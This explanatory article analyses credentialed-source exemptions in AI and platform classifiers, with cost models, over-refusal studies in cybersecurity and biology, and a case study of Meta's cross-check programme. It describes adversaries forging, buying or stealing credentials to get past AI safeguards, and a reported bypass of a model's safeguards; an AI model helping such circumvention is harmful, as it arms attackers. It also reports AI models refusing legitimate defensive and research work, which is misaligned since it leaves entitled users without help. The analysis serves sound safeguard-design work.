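# Credentialed-source exemptions in AI classifiers: how they work, how adversaries exploit them, and how to design them

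## What a credentialed-source exemption is

A credentialed-source exemption is a rule that makes an automated classifier more lenient towards sources that hold a credential, such as a verified account, a press registration or membership of an approved security-research organisation. The classifier scores content or requests and triggers an action, such as blocking, above a set score. Social media platforms run classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on users' requests and their models' answers. An exemption spares trusted sources some of the classifier's mistakes, but it also gives adversaries a reason to forge, steal, buy or take over credentials.

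Security testing is the clearest case. A company hires a penetration tester to attack its systems and report the weak points. When a flaw in widely used web software becomes public, the tester asks an AI model for code that exploits it, to check that the company's fix works. A criminal trying to break into the company asks for the same code, perhaps in the same words. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a request of this kind and the responses to it. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a defender OpenAI had vetted, it wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

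A dual-use request is one that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies penetration testing as high-risk dual use and distinguishes legitimate from harmful testing by who is doing it and under what authorisation. When Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it expected to block such work until it had better controls for limiting access to trusted people.

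Biology has the same problem. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to evade immunity. Refusing everyone fails the researcher, but answering everyone lets an adversary get help with a plainly harmful project by splitting it into ordinary-looking questions.

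Asking senders to explain themselves helps little, because an adversary can type any explanation, and explanations can make a model more likely to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending live systems in a US national competition. The three models in the study, which date from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned being authorised and 11.6% when they didn't. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often in sensitive requests, which would explain some of the gap. But when the researchers reworded the requests to remove the claims, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Newer models may behave differently, but whatever the model, nothing outside the conversation backs a typed claim.

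### The threshold trade-off

The operator of a classifier picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Some harmless items score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A low threshold leads to over-blocking, where the system blocks or removes items the rules allow (false positives), while a high one leads to missed misuse, where harmful items get through (false negatives). The invented figures below show one classifier at three thresholds, applied to 100,000 requests of which 1,000 are harmful.

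| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Permitted, blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 594 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 200 | 198 | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 spares 1,386 legitimate requests and lets 50 more harmful ones through, or about 28 spared for each extra miss. Raising it again to 0.7 spares only 396 more and lets another 100 harmful ones through, or about four spared for each extra miss. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it chose a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5, with classifiers that blocked many requests that were probably benign so as to miss fewer dangerous ones.

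An error rate depends heavily on its denominator. At a threshold of 0.7, one block in five is wrong, but wrong blocks affect only about 2 requests in 1,000. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* give a real example, in which about one in ten removals was a mistake but less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content that users produced was removed by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the mistake rate for the following quarter at about the same level, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled the number of false positives.

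An average can also hide a burden on a few people, because a classifier that almost never affects the general public can be a daily obstacle to the one profession whose work resembles the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newest flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. Campbell and colleagues found a rate of 12.2% among student defenders, but the two studies measured different safeguards on different subjects, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

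According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States in about a quarter, partly by requiring more confidence before automated removal. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, while most other categories barely changed. Meta attributed the rise to both an increase in sharing and its own effort to reduce mistakes. These results are consistent with a trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations, but they don't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds, because Meta also switched off some faulty systems, added signals to others and introduced more layers of review.

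Unlike moving the threshold, a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier on more detailed rules in August 2026 and cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday questions about health and education. The classifier still blocked queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and for those Anthropic looked to trusted access for verified researchers. Retraining can't separate two identical requests, because the classifier has only their text to go on.

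An exemption changes how a classifier treats some senders and keeps the threshold the same for everyone else. Suppose that 300 of the 594 requests wrongly blocked at threshold 0.5 came from penetration testers. Exempting testers from the block would remove those 300 errors, but it would also let through any harmful requests sent under a tester's credential. The number of such requests depends on who can get a credential.

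### Credential, issuer, holder and relying system

A credential is checkable evidence of a source's identity, affiliation or status. An issuer grants it, a holder has it, and a relying system checks it and changes its behaviour accordingly. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), published by the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), illustrates these roles with a university degree. The university issues the degree, the graduate holds it, and an employer's computer system checks it before the employer decides whether to hire.

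Names vary between sources. The consortium calls the checking party a "verifier", while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it a "relying party". NIST's *Digital Identity Model* also reserves the word "credential" for something else. One organisation can be both issuer and relying system, as when a platform issues verified badges and then treats badge-holders more leniently. Anthropic fills both roles in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives approved security workers looser safeguards, though its decisions rely on passports, business registrations and professional certificates from other issuers. An applicant who submits a false document can therefore obtain a genuine credential.

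The credential must be checkable because a rule about senders works only if the system can tell them apart. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

A successful check establishes that a credential came from its issuer and is still current. The issuer may have got the facts wrong, and W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) explicitly warns that a verifiable credential need not contain true claims. A correctly identified holder may also do harm. The person presenting the credential may not be its holder, which is why systems use binding, a technical link between a credential and the particular account, device or request that uses it. Without binding,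 a credential works as proof of identity for whoever presents it, like what NIST's *Glossary* calls a bearer assertion.

Operators apply credentials through an allowlist or trust tiers. An allowlist is a list of sources that are automatically exempt. Trust tiers are levels of treatment, each with its own entry requirements, permissions and monitoring.

### Five effects of a credential

The bluntest kind of exemption skips the classifier when a user has the right credential. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a limited version, in which Anthropic offered vetted organisations "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" in its new safeguards. Those safeguards at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic kept monitoring the exempt users and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on. While a classifier is off, only the model's own training can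 stop a harmful request, though monitoring may detect it afterwards.

A credential can instead delay the classifier's action until someone reviews the case, as in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for prominent accounts. A harmful post stays visible until then. Delay works much better for posts than for an AI model's answers, because a platform can still remove a post later but can't take back an answer the user has already received.

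Raising the threshold for credential holders exempts less than skipping the classifier, since very high-scoring items are still blocked. OpenAI's vetted defenders get fewer classifier refusals in work such as malware analysis, but are still blocked from stealing logins and deploying malware. OpenAI may have raised the threshold, shortened the list of blocked subjects, or done some of both. An exemption can also be limited to particular requests. In Daybreak, the programme's current form, OpenAI lets users of its Codex app turn on reduced refusals for a single request.

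Some exemptions unlock a capability that is blocked by default. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a set of proposals for giving cyber defenders an advantage, includes a scheme in which developers would block requests for working exploits from most users but allow them from authorised researchers. A credential may also give access to a separate model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but did not aim to make it much more skilled. When asked to try an exploit on a live target, GPT-5.5 refused even a vetted defender, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it against a test service.

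The burden on legitimate users depends on what was available before. Wybitul observes that if an operator demands verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal or get verified. Safety is also preserved, provided the verification is strict enough to deter most adversaries. If the operator restricts material that was freely available, every honest user who needs it has to spend time and complete paperwork to get it, and the operator has to show that the added safety justifies this burden.

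Finally, a credential can give priority to its holder's reports about other people. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators award "trusted flagger" status to organisations with expertise in identifying illegal content, though platforms still decide what to do about the content these organisations report. Platforms must give their notices priority and decide on them without undue delay (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) limit this priority to each flagger's designated area of expertise.

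Giving priority to trusted reporters' reports carries the opposite risk from letting sources bypass a classifier, delay it or unlock a capability. Adversaries can use those other exemptions to get harmful material through, but with a trusted reporter's credential they can press a platform into removing lawful material, such as a critic's or competitor's posts. The harm falls on a third party, and because it is over-blocking, an auditor who counts only missed misuse will never find it.

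### Impersonation and capture

Impersonation is one of two ways adversaries exploit credentials. It means using a credential without being its rightful holder, or gaining admission under a false identity. For example, a propagandist might forge a press card, or a thief might trick a verified journalist out of a password. A penetration tester might lend a login to a friend outside the programme, or a dealer might sell an approved account to a stranger. At admission, a fraudster could apply in the name of a real security firm with invented test reports.

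Capture happens when a genuine credential holder or issuer comes to serve an adversary through purchase, pressure, infiltration or a change of conduct. For example, a government might pressure a registered newspaper until it prints what officials want, or an issuer's employee might take bribes to approve applicants who should fail.

An adversary can use money for either impersonation or capture. Someone who buys an account's login is an impersonator, because the issuer approved a different person. Someone who buys the company that holds the account has captured it. The name on the credential is still correct, and every identity check still passes. Binding and careful admission therefore do a lot to prevent impersonation but almost nothing to prevent capture. To deal with capture, the operator has to rely on watching how holders behave and on revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before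 it expires.

The relying system may not be able to distinguish a theft from a capture at first, because in both cases a trusted account starts sending requests that do not fit its stated work. After a theft, the operator can lock out the thief and return the account to its owner with new keys. This does not work after a capture, because the owner receiving the new keys is the adversary.

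## Deciding whether an exemption is worth its risk

An operator needs six numbers for a fixed period, such as a year, to weigh the wrongful blocks an exemption removes against the misuse it lets through. The group sends B benign requests and M malicious ones. The classifier blocks a share f of the benign requests (the false-positive rate) and a share t of the malicious ones. Each wrongful block does harm c, and each malicious request that gets through does harm h, measured in the same unit.

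While the classifier is on, wrongful blocks cost B·f·c. A full exemption removes that cost but releases the M·t malicious requests that the classifier was catching, which do M·t·h of harm. The other malicious requests get through either way, so they drop out of the sum. The exemption pays when

B·f·c > M·t·h

In an invented example, a group sends a million benign requests, of which the classifier wrongly blocks 2%, and the classifier catches 90% of misuse. A wrongful block counts as a loss of 1 and a missed misuse as a loss of 1,000. Exempting the group avoids a loss of 20,000 from wrongful blocks but adds an average loss of 900 for each malicious request, because the classifier would have caught 90% of them. The exemption therefore breaks even at about 22 malicious requests. The operator comes out 11,000 ahead if there are 10 and 70,000 behind if there are 100.

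The condition can also be written as M/B < (f/t)·(c/h), which in the example allows one malicious request in 45,000. If 99.99% of a group's requests were honest, its share of malicious requests would still be more than four times that limit. The case for exempting a group is stronger when the classifier is bad at telling the group's honest work from misuse, because f is then high relative to t.

This calculation leaves out any effort the exemption frees. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) models airports that give lighter screening to passengers who pass a background check. In one case, screening catches 60% of attackers, half of all travellers join the programme, and the airport halves the effort it spends on each member. Detection falls to about 37% in the trusted line, but rises to about 75% in the public line if the freed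 staff move there. Overall detection then improves unless more than about 39% of attackers get into the trusted line. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) likewise makes the benefit conditional on using the saved resources to screen everyone else. Skipping an automated classifier frees few resources an operator could use elsewhere, so the argument applies mainly to exemptions from human review.

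### Measured over-blocking in security and biology

The 2% in the example is low for specialists. Campbell and colleagues found that student defenders met refusals on 12.2% of their requests overall. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs. Rates also vary within chemistry. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% from a much harder one. An operator should therefore measure f on the group's own requests.

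In biology, two studies from July 2026 measured both f and t. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, which resembled antivenom research, named a cobra toxin. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file revealed that it was a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the AI companies' own filters, which apparently reacted to the wording of requests.

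When f is at least as high as t, the classifier does so little good that the example's costs would justify an exemption even if one request in 1,000 were malicious. But the researchers hid the hazards on purpose, and t would be higher for crude requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models direct questions, of which 398 were dangerous or dual-use and 144 were benign. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, refused 96.4% of the dangerous or dual-use questions and 23.7% of the benign ones. At those rates, the example's costs would justify an exemption with up to about 246 malicious requests per million benign ones, 11 times as many as before. Most of the models, however, refused less than 2% of the benign questions.

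*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals on 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and on 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. These figures predate Anthropic's August retraining of the biology classifier.

| Test | Harmless work refused (f) | Harmful requests refused (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 90% |
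| Campbell and colleagues: cyber defence | 12.2% | Not measured |
| Wintermute and colleagues: biology tasks for agents | 7–74% | 1–62% |
| Marshall and colleagues: biology questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues: medical questions, Claude Fable 5 | 8.0–99.4% | Not measured |

The biology tests concentrate on subjects that safeguards screen closely. A working biologist also asks for help with spreadsheets and emails, so f would be lower across all of the biologist's requests. An operator can count all requests or only the sensitive ones, as long as B and f cover the same set.

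The harm from a wrongful block, c, also varies. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass blocked queries to a less capable model, which lowers c because the user still gets an answer. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this fallback when they used the API. All 1,945 of their refused items came back labelled as Fable 5. Automated work can raise c. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent may fail silently and leave a system exposed.

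An exemption rarely saves all of B·f·c. Anthropic tells approved security users that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work. In 2026, SC Media reported complaints that Claude failed to recognise approved exemptions when users accessed it through the API.

### What a credential is worth to an adversary

So far M has been fixed, but an exemption gives adversaries a reason to join the group. Suppose a successful misuse is worth $10,000 to an adversary. If the classifier catches 90% of attempts, each attempt is worth $1,000 on average. Under a full exemption, each is worth $10,000. The exemption adds $9,000 per attempt, so any credential that costs less will attract buyers, forgers and thieves. A classifier that catches more attempts makes the credential more valuable, because attempts without it are worth less.

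The $9,000 is the value of a single use, so a credential that survives ten misuses is worth $90,000. An adversary who can cheaply retry against the classifier would pay less for a credential. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less than this, because similar requests tend to get the same result and operators ban accounts that keep trying.

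Adversaries also won't pay for a credential that unlocks what they can get free elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model they tested, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous or dual-use questions. They scored whether an answer contained what the user asked for, not whether it was accurate, so a more capable model could still be worth paying for. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. A credential that unlocked only the ability to find such flaws would be worth very little to an adversary, and the extra harm h from misusing it would also be small.

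**Narrower scope.** Suppose a partial exemption lowers the catch rate from 90% to 60% instead of to zero. The adversary's gain drops from $9,000 to $3,000, and each malicious request costs the operator 300 instead of 900. If the partial exemption still removes 80% of the wrongful blocks, it saves 16,000 and breaks even at about 53 malicious requests. If it removes only a third of them, it breaks even at about 22, the same as a full exemption. The operator should therefore keep blocking whatever helps attackers much more than defenders. Anthropic uses this test to decide which cyber activities to prohibit outright, such as ransomware. It also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading detection, so a narrower scope blocks some legitimate work.

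A credential that costs more than $9,000 to obtain is not worth buying for a single misuse. What an applicant pays for the identity check is a small part of that cost. Wybitul puts commercial checks at under $2 per user, which would not deter anyone with $9,000 at stake. The cost that matters is the price of a convincing false identity, or of a real person willing to be traced. A stricter application also burdens honest applicants. If the group has 2,000 members and the added burden on each is equivalent to four wrongful blocks, the saving falls from 20,000 wrongful blocks to the equivalent of 12,000, and the break-even point falls from 22 malicious requests to 13. The stricter check therefore has to keep out about nine malicious requests to be worthwhile. It also does harm when it rejects honest applicants, who go on being wrongly blocked.

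**Faster revocation.** If a stolen credential sends one malicious request a day and the operator takes a month to revoke it, the thief sends 30 requests, which alone exceeds the break-even point. If the operator takes five days, the group can have four such thefts without passing that point, and each stolen credential is worth $45,000 to the thief instead of $270,000. However, an adversary who expects quick revocation may send all the requests on the first day, and revocation can't undo a misuse that needs only one answer.

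### Why M and h are hard to estimate

An estimate of M based on the group's past behaviour is likely to be too low, because before launch adversaries had no reason to pose as members or corrupt real ones. Jackson and colleagues describe three ways for terrorists to exploit lighter screening, all of which become worthwhile only once the programme exists: apply for trusted status themselves, trick or coerce trusted travellers into carrying weapons, or recruit them. Adversaries already go to such trouble for ordinary accounts. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, companies that copy a model's abilities by harvesting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. Adverse selection among applicants can raise M further, since those with most to gain from an exemption have most reason to apply.

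The margin for error is small. An exemption that appeared to have a net benefit of 11,000 with 10 malicious requests becomes a net loss after 13 more, which one person with stolen credentials could send in an afternoon.

Even when a trial finds no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, reports no wrongful refusals among 288 legitimate research plans, but the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is still 1.03%. The same statistics apply to misuse. To be 95% confident that a group sends fewer than 22 malicious requests per million, an operator would have to examine about 135,000 requests and find none. Even that result would not account for adversaries who arrive later. The operator can keep counting after launch by having the classifier score exempt requests without blocking them, but this method will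 still miss some misuse.

Rare catastrophes make h even harder to estimate. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 misuses do 100 units of harm each and the last does 900,000, so the average is about 1,000. An operator who studies 200 past cases has an 82% chance of seeing none of the disasters. The operator would then estimate h at 100 and calculate a break-even point of 222 malicious requests, which is ten times too high.

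When h is this uncertain, the operator can calculate how large it would have to be for the exemption to do more harm than good. With 10 malicious requests, the answer is about 2,200 wrongful blocks. A minor intrusion might do less harm than that, but help with a biological weapon would do vastly more. With h at 10 million, the exemption would do more harm than good on average if the chance of a single malicious request exceeded about 0.2%. Anthropic cited potential catastrophe as its reason for blocking almost all biology at Fable 5's launch, although it knew this would frustrate many legitimate users.

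### Alternatives that need no credential

A better classifier lowers f for everyone without creating exempt access that adversaries could buy. It also weakens the case for an exemption. If f falls from 2% to 0.8% in the example, exempting the group saves only 8,000 and breaks even at about nine malicious requests.

Recent improvements have been about this large. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool than Fable 5's had. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let all users search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sent requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to less capable models, so the professionals with the strongest claim to an exemption gained least. Marshall and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous or dual-use questions in one 2026 test run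 and 73.5% in a later run that year, while its results on benign questions changed by no more than about two percentage points.

Progress in reducing false flags can also reverse. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flagged more routine coding. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cyber work.

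Some errors come from judging a request by how its sender describes it. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different preambles, and all three models refused one and accepted the other. They propose grading the technical content instead: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, the harm it could do, the expertise it supplies, its value to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This would remove the inconsistency, but it would not help when attackers and legitimate users send identical requests, or when an attacker splits a job into innocent-looking parts.

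A second possibility is to review the decisions most likely to be wrong, whoever sent the request. Meta reviews posts this way. Cunningham and colleagues automated this kind of review for an AI model. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier.

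Suppose such a review releases three-quarters of the example's wrongly blocked requests and, by mistake, 2% of the malicious requests the classifier caught. With 100 malicious requests, it saves 15,000 and causes 1,800 of harm. The operator gains 13,200, minus the cost of the review, whereas a full exemption would have lost 70,000. These results depend on the review having better judgement or more information than the classifier.

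Quick appeals reduce c without changing f. If a fast reversal cuts the average harm of a wrongful block from 1 to 0.3, the exemption prevents only 6,000 units of harm and breaks even at about seven malicious requests. Appeals work better for someone whose post was removed than for a defender in the middle of an attack, and an agent working unattended may have nobody to file one. Adversaries can appeal too, and may learn from the replies where the classifier's boundary lies.

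An operator should usually try these measures first and then recalculate with the lower f and c. This order fits the goal in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* that very few users should need the company's trusted-access programme. An exemption is most useful for the dual-use requests that these measures don't resolve.

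## Choosing what the credential switches off: Meta's cross-check

An operator that exempts a group must also choose what the credential switches off. In the best-documented example, cross-check, Meta ran three kinds of exemption side by side on Facebook and Instagram. One guaranteed certain accounts extra human review before Meta removed their posts. Another offered extra review to any post an algorithm selected. The third exempted certain accounts from certain kinds of enforcement.

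Cross-check began in 2013, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to its lists. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and entities such as pages. Unlike a verified account's blue tick, being on a list was secret, even from the account holder.

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen, and described cross-check as a way for influential users to escape normal moderation. Later that month, in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its content decisions, for advice on choosing what to review and managing the programme. The Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December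 2022. The opinion's figures came from Meta and cover 2021 and 2022. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions and refused to identify the protected accounts, citing users' privacy.

Meta had good reason to want some kind of second check. It attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even at 99% accuracy it would have made a million mistakes daily.

### How Meta reviewed posts from listed accounts

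Meta called the list-based path Early Response Secondary Review. When a classifier or a human reviewer found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed the post or covered it with a warning screen. A post from a listed account stayed up while it went through as many as five reviews:

1. A classifier or a human reviewer flagged the post.
2. A regional "market team", with knowledge of the language and country, looked at it.
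3. The Early Response Team, which knew the policies better, looked at it. This was the first stage at which Meta could remove the post.
4. In difficult or risky cases, that team consulted subject experts and the public policy, communications and legal departments.
5. On rare occasions, Meta's senior leadership decided.

The post remained fully visible throughout, and users could like and share it. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed. Meta could remove it only if the market team and the Early Response Team both confirmed the original finding.

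Extra reviews of this kind prevent more wrongful removals but also leave up more posts that break the rules. Suppose each human reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. After two human reviews, Meta would remove only 1% of the harmless posts that its classifier wrongly flagged, but it would leave up 19% of the flagged posts that did break the rules. After four, it would leave up 34% of them.

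The Early Response Team could also make exceptions that ordinary reviewers could not, such as when a post was newsworthy or broke the letter of a rule but not its spirit. Only about 0.01% of the content Meta identified for enforcement reached reviewers with this power through cross-check. Listed accounts therefore got more lenient rules as well as more reviewers, and the Oversight Board said Meta's claim that it applied the same policies to everyone was misleading. The additional reviewers were not always better informed, since the Early Response Team had no regional or language expertise and relied on translations and notes from the market teams.

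Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision. The average was about 12 days for posts by US users and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post stayed in the queue for 222 days. Meta explained that it reviewed the most serious suspected violations first, so the longest waits were for minor ones. But it also told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so most of a post's audience had probably seen it by the time Meta removed it after five days.

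Serious violations could also stay up long enough to do great harm. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person, without that person's consent, to an account with more than 100 million followers. The video stayed up for over a day and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. The delay was much shorter than average, so even a fairly quick review queue would not have prevented the harm.

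Meta normally disabled accounts for such a post, but it only removed Neymar's post. It later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. His credential apparently switched off the penalty as well as the immediate removal. The Board couldn't tell how common this was, because Meta had no statistically significant data comparing penalties for cross-checked accounts with those for others. An operator that wants to delay removals has to decide separately whether to change penalties too, and then record the penalties it applies.

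### Content-based review and technical corrections

In 2021 Meta added General Secondary Review, which was open to posts from any account. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker scored each flagged post on the sensitivity of its topic and account, the severity of the planned enforcement, the probability of a false positive and how many people were likely to see it. High-scoring posts stayed up while they waited for human review. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision.

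The market teams had to review listed accounts first. When there were too few reviewers, listed accounts' posts stayed up longer, including those that broke the rules, while ordinary users' posts left their queue unreviewed and Meta removed them. Reviewers overturned about 80% of the original decisions they checked in the ordinary users' queue in February 2022, and about 70% between March and May. If the unreviewed posts were similar, 70% to 80% of the removals made without review were mistakes. Meta's removals as a whole were more accurate than that, because the ranker selected likely errors for this queue.

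Content-based review still depended partly on who was posting. Account sensitivity was one of the two most heavily weighted factors in the ranker, and Meta based it largely on the lists.

Meta's "technical corrections" went further than either form of review. They blocked enforcement against a particular account for a particular type of violation, with no human review. Meta applied them about a thousand times a day, mainly for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation. For example, some protected reputable publishers whose frequent posting set off the spam classifier. An exemption like this can easily meet the break-even condition, because the classifier is often wrong about these accounts and a missed spam post does little harm.

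| | List-based review | Content-based review | Technical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could benefit | Accounts on a list | Any account with a high-ranking post | Chosen accounts, for one type of violation |
| Flagged post during review | Stayed up | Stayed up | No review |
| If no reviewer was free | Stayed up | Removed after two to four days | Stayed up |
| Original decisions overturned | 30–90% | About 70–80% | Not applicable |

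Narrow corrections could add up to a broad exemption. Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that different teams had applied different corrections to the same account, which then escaped many kinds of enforcement. Meta had not intended this, but no one was tracking the total. For example, one team might exempt a broadcaster from the spam rules because it posts constantly, and another from the impersonation rules because it runs many regional pages. Each exemption is reasonable on its own, but a thief who takes over the account gets both. The operator can prevent this by keeping one record of everything switched off for each account and requiring approval for the combination. The Board also urged Meta to search regularly for exemptions left over from older systems.

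### What an overturn rate shows

Meta judged cross-check mainly by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers eventually found harmless. On the list-based path, the rate ranged from 30% to 90%, depending on the period. Meta wanted it to be high, because a low rate would mean Meta was giving extra review to the wrong posts.

If 90% of 1,000 flagged posts are harmless, the delay saves 900 posts from wrongful removal and keeps 100 harmful ones visible for days. If only 30% are harmless, it saves 300 and keeps 700 harmful ones visible. By the break-even condition, the delay is worthwhile at 30% only if wrongly removing a post does more than 2.3 times as much harm as showing a harmful one during the review. At 90%, it is worthwhile even if a wrongful removal does only an eighth as much harm.

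This calculation assumes that the overturns were correct, but an overturn shows only that a later reviewer disagreed with the first decision. The first decision may have been wrong, the later reviewer may have made an exception that ordinary users never get, or the reviewer may have wanted to avoid trouble with a powerful person. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

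An overturn rate also doesn't reflect how many people saw the harmful posts. Neymar's post, with 56 million views, counts the same as a post that 50 people saw. The Board asked Meta to report how many views violating posts received during review, but Meta declined.

An operator can test whether its decisions are accurate by giving a random sample of them to independent reviewers who don't know the original decision or the account's name. The reviewers may still need to know the account holder's role, since a picture of an armed group means something different when a war correspondent posts it. If they would remove many of the posts that the original reviewers left up, a high overturn rate is a sign of leniency.

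### How commercial interests shaped the list

Meta publicly defended cross-check by arguing that classifiers misjudge some important speech. Its examples included people who repost hate speech aimed at them in order to condemn it, and journalists in conflict zones where banned organisations operate. The Oversight Board accepted that such mistakes happen and had reversed several itself. Extra review can also protect dissidents from opponents who file many false reports.

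Cross-check also protected Meta's business. A mistaken removal could cut an advertiser off from its customers and damage Meta's revenue and reputation. Meta told the Board that it generally prioritized preventing false positives over limiting views of violating content, because of "the perception of censorship".

Business concerns heavily influenced who got protection under cross-check. Meta rated accounts partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, and gave the highest rating where the chief executive might get involved. It had a dedicated team to enrol government officials, and it used advertising spending or revenue as one criterion for businesses. But it had no comprehensive system for finding journalists and human-rights defenders who needed protection. The United States and Canada, where Meta earned the most per user, had 9% of Facebook's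 monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the content reviewed on the list-based path.

The Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme more to satisfy business concerns than to protect vulnerable voices. This is commercial capture, in which an operator starts to run an exemption list for its own revenue, and it can happen without forged credentials or bribes. In the break-even condition, the operator measures the harm of a wrongful block by its own losses, while other people suffer most of the harm from missed misuse. On that measure, a celebrity who can call an executive deserves more protection than an unknown reporter in a war zone, even if the classifier makes many more mistakes about the reporter.

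### The Board's recommendations and Meta's response

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, rejected five, and was still assessing one. The table shows Meta's responses to the recommendations that most affect the design of an exemption.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Hide or remove severe content during review | Accepted. Meta said it already removed some "extremely high severity" content |
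| Bar technical corrections for severe violations | Accepted |
| Separate business partners from public-interest speakers | Accepted in part, "wherever possible" |
| Publish the criteria for the list | Accepted in part. Meta would publish categories but not detailed criteria |
| Audit every listed account at least once a year | Accepted in part. Some former officials and other civic figures would wait three years |
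| Have employees from two teams approve each addition | Accepted in part. Meta offered audits and quality checks but no second approver |
| Remove accounts that repeatedly break the rules | Accepted in part. Violations would bring forward an audit |
| Mark many of the protected accounts publicly | Rejected |

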